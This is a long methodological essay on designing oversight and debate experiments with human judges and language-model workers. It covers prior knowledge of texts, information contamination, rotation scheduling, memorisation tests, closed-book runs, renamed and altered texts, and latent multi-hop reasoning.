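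Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* (2025), which they later shortened into a conference paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions from many subjects, longer conversations went with worse answers. One might expect the opposite if careful questioning had produced the benefit.

| Messages from the person, on average | Right answers | Wrong answers |
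|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original study | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, repeat with a stronger model | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original study | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, repeat with a stronger model | 4.35 | 4.59 |

In the original MMLU data, people did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On QuALITY, the difference between asking and not asking was negligible in the original study and not statistically significant in the replication. QuALITY participants had five minutes with a long story they had never seen, so they had little knowledge to use.

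A person who answers the questions he already knows and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking anything the model wrote. Suppose he knows the answers to 30% of the questions. If he guesses among four options on the rest, he is right 47.5% of the time. The model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions he knows and on those he doesn't. If he copies the model instead of guessing, he is right 72% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96.5%, so his knowledge adds only 1.5 points. The first result is therefore not evidence that people can supervise much stronger models.

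The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this. Easy questions need fewer messages and get more right answers, so the same pattern could appear even if everybody questioned the model carefully. Bowman and colleagues would have needed to record each person's answer before the chat to find out which explanation is correct.

Recchia and colleagues did record this in an experiment with 192 people and questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose two-option questions that people were unlikely to answer much better than chance without help. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. When people also saw the model's arguments for both answers, they reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. People who knew little about the subject therefore showed no significant benefit over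 the model alone, as the explanation predicts. But the questions, model and participants all differed from those in the earlier study, so this is only moderate support.

### Looking things up

A judge who doesn't know the text can still find it during the task, and verbatim quotes make this easy. Searching online for the quote about activists who are "rich kids angry at their parents" would probably turn up the whole review. The QuALITY stories are free to read on Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books.

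Judges need the quotes to catch lies, so experimenters can't just remove them. When Khan and colleagues left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate, since a debater could make up a story to fit the wrong answer. Showing quotes as images would prevent copying, but a judge could still search for the text by typing eight words from a quote.

The no-text baseline probably won't reveal whether judges are looking up the text. People in the baseline group see only a claim or a question, so they have less to search with than judges who see quotes. They could score 50% even if judges in the main experiment were finding the text. An experimenter could test for this by giving some judges genuine quotes and others close paraphrases that a search engine won't match. If the judges with genuine quotes do better, some of them may be looking up the text, but the paraphrases may also have lost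 something that the quotes conveyed.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) gives an idea of how often paid online workers turn to outside tools. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures each. Half the participants knew that a graduate student would grade them, and half knew that ChatGPT would. The researchers recorded whether people pasted text into the answer box, as a sign that they had used something outside the task. Participants pasted text for 10.4% of captions when the grader was human and 20.1% when it was ChatGPT.

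Far fewer people admitted getting help. When Almog and colleagues asked whether participants had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 of the 208 said yes. They then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, and 29 people predicted that it would. Only 13 of the 26 people who had pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds made that prediction. Another 13 people made it without having pasted anything, so counting pastes would have missed them.

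These numbers don't carry over directly to hidden-text experiments. The captions task involved no secret, and people had more reason to use a tool for it because writing takes more effort than giving a probability. A judge can also benefit from a search without pasting anything into the answer box. The experiment ran in November 2024, and people have probably become more used to AI tools since then. Still, the figures are a good reason not to rely on participants' own reports.

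Banning outside help is easy, but it may also prompt people to consider it. Almog and colleagues left pasting possible because they feared that blocking it would encourage participants to game the task. They cite estimates that about 30% of workers used language models in one online summarising task, and that restricting copying and pasting halved that share, which would still leave about 15% using them.

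In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told people not to use Google or any other service to check the assistant's answers. In their second experiment, they allowed web searches, banned AI chatbots, and had participants record their screens. A recording will show a forbidden search on the same computer but not one on a phone. Supervising people in a room would detect both, but it limits how many can take part.

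### Obscure texts and famous ones

A judge is less likely to have read an obscure text, but the text may still be easy to find. Few people know the Gutenberg stories, for example, and anyone can download them. They are also a poor choice for experiments with model judges, because a model may well have been trained on them.

Famous sources also have advantages. Ebert wrote many reviews in a fairly uniform style, so an experimenter can sample from them at random and repeat the experiment with new ones. Readers need less background to understand a quote about a familiar film than one about the politics of an imaginary planet. If every short quote needs an explanation, judges may fail for reasons unrelated to splitting up the work.

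An experimenter who uses film reviews could group them by how well known the films are and compare the baselines. If people guess right more often about popular films than about obscure ones, they are probably using what they already know about the films. The experimenter could then keep only the reviews of obscure films.

The safest text is one written for the experiment and never published, because no judge can remember it or find it online. But good texts take time to write, and they may be simpler and more neatly organised than real ones. Each text also becomes less safe with use, as participants talk about it and researchers publish their datasets.

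Experimenters also have to account for what judges learn about a subject as they work. Michael and colleagues note that a project with many judgments needs a steady supply of questions that its judges know nothing about. Stories work well for this because a judge learns little about one invented plot from reading another. They expect such questions to be harder to find in other fields.

### Asking people what they know

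Screening questions can remove people who know the text, but they can also give away the topic. If an experimenter asks a judge whether he has read Roger Ebert's review of a named film, the judge learns which film the quotes come from, even if he honestly answers "no". He may have seen the film, and he can now look it up.

Experimenters can reveal less about the text by asking a broader question. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever learned a "constructed language", with Esperanto as the example, so they didn't have to mention Lojban. But a broad question excludes more people than necessary, since someone who speaks Esperanto may know no Lojban. For films, an experimenter could list twenty titles and ask people which they have seen. But a judge who later reads a quote about rich young activists may remember a title from the list that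 fits.

Screening also makes it harder to find enough people. Recchia and colleagues originally wanted participants with no professional experience in medicine or law and no experience with Lojban. So many people dropped out of a preliminary test that the researchers opened the first experiment to almost anyone in the United Kingdom with a good record on the recruitment site. In the second experiment, 16 of 116 people had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law.

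Asking people after the task whether they already knew the film avoids giving anything away while they work. The experimenter should pay them the same whatever they answer, so that nobody loses money by admitting to having seen it. Some will still forget or lie, and the experimenter has to replace the judgments of those who say they knew the film. If that is 10% of judges, he needs about 11% more judgments to make up the number. Before discarding their judgments, he can compare their accuracy with everyone else's on the same steps to estimate roughly how much the knowledge helped.

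## What happens when one worker handles several parts of the same problem?

A judge who has never seen a review can still learn its contents during the experiment, one window at a time. If he judges the kite quote on Monday and a quote about the heroine from the same review on Tuesday, he has more information on Tuesday than that window contains, because he remembers the first window even though the design separates the two.

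In the unfinished album-review tree that Ought described in 2019, 22 participants did 195 assignments, or about nine each. Each participant could be new to the tree only once, so at least 173 of the assignments (89%) went to people who had worked on it before. At 650 characters per assignment, the average participant could have read up to about 5,800 characters, which is more than a typical film review. The real figure was probably much lower, because windows overlapped and held questions and answers as well as quotes. Some assignments may also have gone to experts, who had read the review anyway, or to a judge returning to his own question.

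Forgetting reduces these leaks a little, since the tree stayed open for more than two months. But a worker can easily remember a general impression, such as that the reviewer was disappointed, and the root question was about exactly that.

### What people infer from fragments

Researchers in crowdsourcing, where many people do small tasks online, have studied a similar problem to protect privacy. They cut a photograph or document into pieces so that workers can process it without learning what it is about.

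Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014), in *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, cut photographs of up to 500 by 500 pixels into square pieces 50 to 300 pixels wide. Workers marked any heads they saw. In a separate test, workers looked at pieces that contained heads and guessed which of ten activities the person was doing, such as fishing or playing the guitar. Increasing the width beyond about 100 pixels barely helped workers find heads, but it made their guesses about the activity depend more and more on the picture. Kajino and colleagues counted wrong guesses as well as right ones because a false inference can also do harm, as it can in contamination.

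Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, in *CrowdMask* (2017), showed people all or part of a face and then asked them to pick out the same person from photographs of six people. They were right about 60% of the time after seeing the whole face, 13% after seeing a third of it and 7.9% after seeing a sixteenth. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the fragments did not appear to help, although the figure for thirds comes from only about 15 answers. People needed to see much less to recognise what kind of thing they were looking at. All ten people who saw a fifth of a face knew it was a face, and so did four of the ten who saw a tenth. Similarly, a judge who sees one quote from a film review may be unable to tell which film it is about but still notice that the reviewer is annoyed.

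People can also infer what they haven't seen. In another test, Kaur and colleagues showed workers one piece of a picture and asked whether the surrounding pieces were likely to contain something sensitive. They pooled the votes of about 15 people per picture. Of the pieces flagged this way, 94.8% were sensitive, and 92.5% of all the sensitive pieces were flagged. The test used only ten pictures, some of them chosen because they contained clear clues, such as a body with the head out of view. Still, the result suggests that the album-review participants could have guessed more than they read, so 5,800 characters is an upper bound only on what they read.

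Neither study measured what one person can work out from several pieces of the same picture. Kajino and colleagues' method prevents this by giving each worker at most one piece. Kaur and colleagues warn that workers who shared their pieces could probably rebuild the picture. A single worker who received all the pieces could probably do the same alone.

The results may also overstate how well cutting protects secrets in prose. Kajino and colleagues expect cutting to work best when the task needs only a small part of the material and the secret can be inferred only from a large part. Reviews often don't meet the second condition, because a sentence like "I wanted to love this film" can reveal the verdict.

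### Ought's precautions

In the film-review experiment, Ought had too few participants to give each step of a tree to a different person, so many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought warned that this could lead to "information contamination".

The harm depends partly on the order in which the worker does the steps. A worker who starts with the top step reads the root claim, so he knows what the kite quote is supposed to prove. If he starts with the kite quote instead, he may find it weak. At the top step he then has to assume that all the subclaims are true, which is hard when he has just decided that one of them probably isn't.

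One of Ought's three precautions was to avoid scheduling people to the same tree more than once "when possible". This is the right idea, but it depends on how many people are available. It is most likely to fail towards the end, when a few steps still need judgments and most of the regular participants have already seen the tree. Ought also had to balance it against other aims, including giving participants a reliable stream of work.

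Ought also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded their judgments if they said yes. This is the weakest of the three precautions, because a judge can report that he remembers the root claim but not whether it raised his estimate from 60% to 70%. He may also keep quiet if he wants more work. Suppose that 40 of 100 judgments come from people who have seen other steps of the tree, and that this changed 20 of their answers. If the judges notice and report 12 of those 20, excluding them leaves 88 judgments, 8 of which (9%) are still affected.

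Ought did not report how many judgments it excluded, so nobody can tell from the results how often participants said yes. It also gave judges more specific instructions about contamination partway through, so early and late participants may have applied different standards. Ought didn't think the changes meaningfully affected the results. Self-reports are still worth collecting because they can reveal things the software can't record, such as a conversation with another participant.

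Finally, each participant saw either the depth-1 or the depth-2 version of an argument. This rule is easy to enforce and doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. It stops a judge from reading the root claim with its quotes at depth 1 and then judging a subclaim at depth 2. But it doesn't stop a participant from judging several steps within the same depth-2 tree, where most of the repeats could occur. Ought also doesn't mention depth 0 when describing the rule. A participant who had guessed whether the bare root claim was true would also know what the quotes were meant to prove.

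### How many people full rotation needs

With full rotation, nobody works on the same problem twice. Ought collected 1,552 judgments on 49 depth-2 trees, or about 32 per tree, so full rotation would have required about 32 people per tree. Adding the 826 judgments at depth 0 and 344 at depth 1 raises the average to about 56 judgments per review.

| Rule | Judgments per step | People needed |
|---|---|---|
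| Nobody judges the same depth-2 tree twice | As collected (7.5 on average) | 32 |
| Nobody meets the same review twice at any depth | As collected | 56 |
| Nobody judges the same depth-2 tree twice | 4 | 17 |
| Nobody meets the same review twice at any depth | 4 | 25 |

These are averages, and a tree with five steps would need more people. They also depend on everyone being available for every review. If everyone is, each of the 56 people would give only about 49 judgments in the whole experiment.

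A smaller pool makes repeats unavoidable. With 20 people and 32 judgments per tree, at least 37% of the depth-2 judgments must come from someone who has already judged that tree. With ten people, the share is at least 68%. Ought could have reduced the problem without recruiting more people if it had stopped at four judgments per step, the minimum it required for its analysis.

Ought wrote that a larger pool would make contamination less likely, but it doesn't seem to have tried one. Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post announcing the results, to ask whether it was the final update, because he couldn't find a later one.

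Rotation also fails if participants talk to each other. Kajino and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group of J people who share information receives at least two of n pieces, when the experimenter hands the pieces to n different people chosen at random from a pool of N:

1 − [C(N−J, n) + J × C(N−J, n−1)] ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. For four steps with one judge each, a pool of 100 and five friends who chat, the chance is 1.2%. If a tree needs 32 judgments, it is 52%, and it would take a pool of about 1,000 people to bring it down to 1%. (The formula somewhat overstates the problem here, because two friends may have judged the same step and have nothing new to tell each other.)

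*Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes using workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to be exchanging information, and selecting workers accordingly. That would be difficult with film reviews, where two judges may agree only because they read the same quotes. An experimenter who knows which workers are friends can treat them as one person when assigning work.

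### Assigning work by exposure

Software can enforce rotation better than a person with a list. It needs a record of what everyone has seen and a rule for what to do when nobody new is available:

1. Whenever a node opens on someone's screen, record the person, the problem, the node, the text shown and the time. This counts as exposure even if he skips the task.
2. When a node needs a worker, rule out everyone who has seen any part of the same problem at any depth.
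3. Choose at random from the people who remain.
4. If nobody remains, leave the node open for a fixed time in case someone new arrives.
5. If nobody does, choose the least exposed person and mark his answer as a repeat.

In the last step, the software should rule out anyone who has seen the root claim from the lower nodes before it compares how many characters people have read. Suppose the kite node is open and only two people are available. Anna has judged the bare root claim, which is about 60 characters long. Ben has judged the subclaim about the heroine and read 400 characters of quotes. Anna has read less, but she knows the root claim, which the judge of the kite quote must not know. Ben is the better choice, although he may have formed an impression of the reviewer.

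For the same reason, people who have to work on a tree twice should start at the bottom. Mosaic's scheduler, as Ought described it in 2018, already had workers resolve subquestions before their parents and kept two people from working on the same workspace at once. It also spread work evenly across the root questions, but that does not keep people away from trees they have seen. One session had five trees. An hour fits at most 40 turns of 90 seconds, so each person could have had up to eight turns on every tree.

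Ought thought that in the long run the question-answering system should schedule its own work by having workers answer questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" That could create a new leak. To answer well, a worker would need to know what user #312 has seen and what the open workspaces contain, which would make them a poor choice for any of those workspaces. An ordinary program can consult the exposure record without this problem.

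### Estimating the damage

Repeats also let an experimenter estimate how much contamination matters. For each step, he can compare the judgments of people who are new to the tree with those of people who have already seen another part of it. Both groups judged the same step, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between them. He then averages the differences over all steps, counting a difference as positive when the repeat judges were closer to the truth.

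The main confounder is practice. People who return to a tree have usually made more judgments overall, and may have become better at the task without remembering anything useful about that tree. To separate practice from memory, the experimenter needs to count each person's previous judgments in the whole experiment as well as those on the current tree. Suppose people are right on 64% of steps in their first week, when every tree is new to them. Later, they are right on 70% of steps in new trees and 74% in trees they have seen before. If half the judgments on new trees came from the first week, comparing all new trees with all familiar ones gives 67% against 74%, a gap of seven points. Comparing only the later judgments gives a gap of four points, so the other three come from practice.

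Differences in skill can also distort the comparison, because the people who do the most work get the most repeats and may be better judges to begin with. Comparing each person's judgments on new trees with their own judgments on familiar ones removes that difference. The scheduler may also give repeats mainly on trees that were unpopular or slow to finish. An experimenter can avoid this by giving a random tenth of the nodes to people who have already seen the tree, and leaving those answers out of the main result. The experimenter should run the comparison before excluding anyone who reports contamination, because excluding them first would remove the judgments being studied.

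Detecting a small effect takes a lot of data. An experimenter would need about 1,250 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, assuming the judgments are independent and either right or wrong. Ought had 1,552 depth-2 judgments. Even if exactly half were repeats, the experiment would often have missed a gap smaller than about six points. Yet a six-point gap in half the judgments raises average accuracy by three points. In the earlier example of five steps that workers get right 80% of the time, this would raise the success rate from 33% to 39%.

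An average difference of zero doesn't prove that repeats are harmless either, since gains and losses can cancel out. Another check is whether each person's answers within a tree are too similar. If a judge rates the steps of one tree lower than other judges do, but doesn't do this in other trees, he has probably made up his mind about the whole argument.

### Keeping experienced workers

After its early experiments, Ought wanted a mostly persistent group of participants, which conflicts with full rotation. Regular participants could become good at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. The relay experiment with programming puzzles had a larger pool and fewer returning players. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to learn to make small contributions and leave things in good order for the next player. Players averaged fewer than three attempts each, so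 many probably stopped before learning this. Players also had trouble trusting code written by strangers, with some reason, since earlier players sometimes introduced bugs. Ought responded by moving to teams.

Experimenters can keep the same group of workers but give them new problems, so that everyone gains experience with the task but sees each text only once. A team of 20 could give four judgments on every step of a five-step tree without anyone seeing the same text twice. At four judgments per step, Ought's 1,552 depth-2 judgments would have covered about 92 trees instead of 49. More trees would have given a better estimate of how often the method works, but each tree's result would have been noisier, which matters because Ought's judges disagreed a lot. The experts would also have had to write almost twice as many arguments.

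Regular judges may still learn things that carry over between problems. If the same few experts write all the claims, for example, a judge may notice that one expert always uses longer quotes when the claim is false. Experimenters can limit this by changing the experts as well, and can check for it by comparing regular judges with new ones on the same steps.

The compromise becomes harder to sustain as trees grow. Ought hoped to reach depth 5 eventually. If every claim above the lowest level has three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and four judgments on each would take 484 people if each person judged only once per tree. A smaller team would have to let people return to the same tree. The scheduler could then keep people only from nodes close to ones they had already judged, such as the parent, its own subclaims and the other subclaims of the same parent. Quotes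 from distant branches probably reveal less about each other than neighbouring subclaims do, but they still come from the same text, and a judge who sees enough of them will have read most of it.

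## What if the worker is a language model that was trained on the text?

Fresh contexts and rotation stop a worker from carrying information between nodes, but they can't remove what a language model learned in training. An experimenter can exclude people who have read the book, but every call to a model uses the same weights, the numbers that store what it learned, so anything it learned about the book is present at every node. Using different models for different nodes helps only if some of them haven't learned the text, and most large models have probably learned a good deal about the same famous books.

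Prior knowledge of the text is easy to detect when a model can recite a page, but harder to detect when the model can recount the plot without the wording, or when it combines facts from its training into a new conclusion without writing down the steps.

### Reciting the text

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured recitation in 200 books and 14 models. They took passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because to reach it a model must give the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% each, on average. They started a new passage every ten characters, so the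 results show which parts of a book a model remembers.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection passed the test. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. With a threshold of 1%, memorised passages covered 91% of the Harry Potter book and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Because books differ this much, an experimenter can't rely on an average over many of them and has to test the one he plans to use.

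Commercial models can also recite their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that two such models reproduced 70% to 77% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, although most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The sample code for Recursive Language Models, which queries subcalls about the House Cup in a Harry Potter book, would therefore be a poor test of whether workers can find answers in the text.

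### Knowing what happens in it

A worker rarely needs a text's exact words. It can answer "What does the reviewer think of the husband?" if it remembers roughly what the review said, so the model's failure to recite a text doesn't show that the text is safe to use.

Protection against this kind of knowledge can weaken quickly. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues filtered the questions in MuSiQue, the dataset from the section on wording, so that models would need the paragraphs to answer them. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B scores over 26 F1 on these questions without any paragraphs.

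Gu and colleagues measured factual knowledge more directly by building two versions of the same small encyclopedia, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto became Metrovale. They wrote 1,200 matching pairs of multi-step questions and tested six models on them. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 F1 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one. The difference, which they call the knowledge advantage gap, measures how much the models gain from knowing about the real people and places.

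In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. Gu and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for names that had not appeared on any page so far. When the models saw only the links, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one such name in 48% of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. One model that had to reach a page about Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page had mentioned Belgium. When the models could also read the pages, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

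The same search would work on a tree of workers, but it catches only what a model writes down.

### Combining facts without writing the steps

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer from March 2026, Evans describes what such a search would miss. A model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the text it reads or writes. Evans gives the example of asking which writer received the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that has to answer immediately must connect Swift with 1989 and 1989 with Camilo José Cela. This is a two-hop question because it requires two facts. A three-hop question requires three.

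This ability undermines the main reason for isolating workers in factored cognition. Stuhlmüller hoped that isolation would force all the important reasoning into the subquestions and answers. But a judge that recognises the film from the kite quote could recall that critics praised it as feminist, conclude that the husband is a target of satire, and return only "85% likely", so people reading the record wouldn't see the other steps.

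The ability looked weak in 2023. In a talk that year, also called *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans described models that had learned two facts from separate documents: a company makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and Pangolin replies in German. When asked to respond as that company's chatbot, the models replied in German more often than chance, but much less reliably than when one fact was enough. They also needed about 300 paraphrases of each fact. In another experiment he described, GPT-4 was asked which of two people was born first. It could recall the birth years but was right only 71% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and barely beat chance when the range was ten years.

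Evans suggested that a model could either retrieve the facts one after another while it answers or have already combined them during training. The second possibility is worse for an experimenter because the model would need to recall only one fact, however many steps the tree contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues found a related ability in 2024. After they trained GPT-3.5 on separate input-output pairs from a hidden function such as 3x + 2, it could write the function as code without working through examples.

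Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran the most useful experiments for judging when a model can combine facts. They taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The results depended on how the models had learned the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Answers without written steps |
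|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, one real and learned in ordinary training | About 20% right |

In the last case, Llama 3 8B knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, but it combined them only roughly a third of the time.

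The result for shared documents is the most worrying for decomposition experiments, because the facts that a tree tries to keep apart usually come from a single text, and a model can combine those more easily. A film review is short, so its facts are close together. Facts from distant chapters of a novel may be harder to combine, since accuracy could fall when Balesni and colleagues put unrelated material between the two facts.

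Some newer results are less alarming. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard model trained on an artificial corpus answered almost no two-hop questions correctly if the linking fact had never appeared in a two-hop example. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a simpler test, with all the facts in the prompt. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a model can retrieve the linking fact correctly and then fail to use it.

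These are small research models, though, and an experimenter would probably use a much stronger one. Evans now calls his 2023 talk somewhat outdated and recommends starting with recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which he calls "a notable update on past work". Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models do better on real facts, but warned that these models may have memorised the answers. I would therefore not rely on the negative results when choosing a current model as a worker.

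### Closed-book runs

The simplest safeguard is the no-text baseline, which researchers usually call a closed-book run when they test a model. It should cover every subquestion as well as the root question. The procedure is:

1. Copy each prompt exactly as the worker would get it, with earlier answers filled in, and delete only the source text.
2. Tell the model to give its best guess, because "I don't know" can hide a partial memory.
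3. Ask each question several times in fresh contexts, both with and without written reasoning.
4. Record which answers are right, and mark those nodes as ones where the model may be using memory.

The repeats matter because a model's answers vary. If it recalls a fact in 30% of attempts, one attempt misses it 70% of the time, while five independent attempts all miss it only 17% of the time.

Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 subquestions correctly with the text and 30 without it. It is better to look separately at the 70 it got wrong without the text than to subtract 30 from 80, because subtracting would be right only if the model could not have found any of those 30 answers in the text. If it answers 52 of the 70 correctly with the text, its accuracy on them is 74%. Memory is less likely to explain this figure, but it is still biased, since the 70 may be harder than the rest.

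The run also detects some reasoning that the model does without writing it down. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) classes latent multi-hop reasoning as a kind of closed-book question answering. If a model can answer the root question immediately without the text, the tree may have added nothing.

### Texts from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a book that didn't exist when its training data ended. OpenAI relied on this in one of the largest decomposition experiments with a language model, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). GPT-3 was trained to summarise each section of a book, then summarise the summaries until one was left. A fixed program divided the book into sections, so no decomposer could leak information through the wording of a subquestion. The designers did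 let the model see summaries of earlier sections so that it could follow the story.

The training books came from GPT-3's own training data, so the model may already have learned them. With older books like these, nobody could have told how much of a summary came from the sections the model was given and how much from what it had already learned. For the main test, Wu and colleagues switched to the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, though on average they were much worse than the human ones.

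The team had that problem with a second test, BookSum, an existing set of books and summaries. They could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of its contents, but after reading the trees they believed the summaries mostly reflected the books' structure and not memory. Reading the trees can reveal a detail that wasn't in the section, but it can't show that the model remembered something the section also contained.

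A new book can also describe old events. One of the 40 was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The model's best summary mentions his election in 2008, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. GPT-3 was not trained on the memoir, but it could have learned about all of these from years of news. The best human summary includes more details specific to the book, such as the influence of Obama's grandmother, Toot. For a book like this, an experimenter should ask about details that the worker could learn only from the book.

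A model may also have seen parts of a book published after its training cutoff. Publishers release extracts and reviewers get early copies, so parts of a book may be online months before it comes out. A company may also train a model further after its announced cutoff, or give it a search tool. The recitation test is a partial check. Cooper and colleagues ran it on Llama models with four books from 2025, after Llama 3.1's July 2024 cutoff. In the results they describe, the models had memorised only copyright notices and popular quotes. This is good evidence that the models had not seen the books, but a model could still know a plot from an early review.

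This protection lasts only until models are trained on the books. Books published in 2020 were new to GPT-3, but an experimenter who repeated the test with a current model would need different ones.

### New texts and invented worlds

As with human judges, an unpublished text is the safest choice, provided the experimenter keeps it offline and uses a service that doesn't train on what customers send. Gu and colleagues automated the slow work of writing such texts. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, renamed everything, and had a language model write more than 6,000 pages. Other researchers now use the result as a standard test. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains AI agents in fictional worlds, includes both versions among its tests to separate reasoning from memorised knowledge.

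New texts can still resemble old ones. If a new detective story begins with a rich man changing his will, a model trained on thousands of detective stories can guess a lot about what follows. If a language model wrote the story, a worker built on the same model may guess even better, because it would tend to choose the same plot. The experimenter can use a closed-book run to measure how often such guesses succeed, and drop the questions where they do.

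### Replacing the names

Replacing names lets an experimenter keep real texts. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues did this in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), using about 313,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Both websites summarise each story in bullet points, which the team turned into questions by removing one name. They worried that a model could fill some gaps without reading the article. In "Could Saccharin help beat X?", for example, X is almost certainly cancer, because the *Daily Mail* often writes about beating cancer.

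Their program identified words that referred to the same person or thing, replaced them with a single marker, and shuffled the markers every time it loaded an article. In a story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, he became "ent212" and Oisin Tymon, the producer he had attacked, became "ent193". The question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson" became a question about ent212, with ent193 as the answer. Shuffling stopped a model from learning that ent212 was always Clarkson.

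This worked well for the models of 2015, which learned mainly from the articles. A current model would probably still recognize this story, because the text describes the host of one of the world's most-watched television shows, who was dropped by his broadcaster after he hit a producer. A high score also doesn't prove deep understanding. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail* questions with fairly simple systems. They thought these scores were close to the highest possible.

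Gu and colleagues changed dates as well as names and kept the new names consistent, so that the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. But the facts still fit together as they do in the real world. The near-zero closed-book score shows that a model can't answer a question about Caleb Ardent from his name alone, but a model that reads a page about his career may still recognise him as Hinton. An experimenter can test this by asking a model to identify the real person or text behind a renamed passage.

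### Altering the facts

An experimenter can also change a fact and see which version the worker gives. In the invented film review from the section on pointers, the husband was a retired general. If the experimenter changes this to "a retired judge" in the window and the worker still answers "general" when asked what the husband did, the answer must have come from outside the window.

Take 100 passages from reviews that the model may know, each with one altered fact and a question about it. The counts here are invented:

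| Answer follows | Count | What the count supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window ("judge") | 78 | The worker used the text when it contradicted any memory | Whether the worker also remembers the original |
| The original ("general") | 13 | The worker remembered the original fact | How often memory helps when it agrees with the window |
| Neither ("policeman", "unclear") | 9 | Very little until somebody reads the answers | Whether the worker misread, guessed or noticed a conflict |

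The 13 answers that follow the original are the strongest evidence, but some could be lucky guesses. To estimate how many, the experimenter can alter 100 similar passages that the model can't know, such as unpublished ones. If the model's answers match the hidden original for 2 of these passages, about 11 of the 13 probably come from memory. The sample is small, so the true share of answers that follow the original could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. If the reviews had not been altered, all 13 answers would have counted as successful reading.

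The model may still know the reviews in the 78 cases. Suppose a closed-book run shows that it knows the original fact in 40 of the 100 cases, including all 13. Then it followed its memory in about a third of those 40 cases and the window in the other 27. In a real tree, nothing contradicts the memory, and many windows don't contain the needed fact, so the model might use what it knows in all 40.

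An experimenter who alters a detail in the text also has to remove clues to the original. If the review still says that the husband "inspects the waiters like privates on parade", a worker could infer "general" from the window, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the worker had remembered it. The same change has to appear in every other window of the tree, or a parent will get answers that contradict each other.

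A model may also take the altered fact for a mistake and correct it. If a passage puts Obama's first election in 2004, an answer of 2008 shows that the model knows American history, not that it remembers the passage. It is therefore best to change details that no other source mentions. The experimenter could also tell the model to answer only from the passage, even if the passage seems wrong. But if the workers in the real tree don't get that instruction, the test will underestimate how much they rely on memory.

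### What a partial window can bring back

A model that fails a closed-book run may still remember the text once it has read part of it. If asked only what the husband did for a living in an unnamed film, it can't tell which film is meant, but the quote about the boy who lost his kite may be enough for it to identify the review. Cooper and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested recitation. A model could continue more passages word for word when given longer openings, up to 800 tokens instead of 50, although it still couldn't continue many others.

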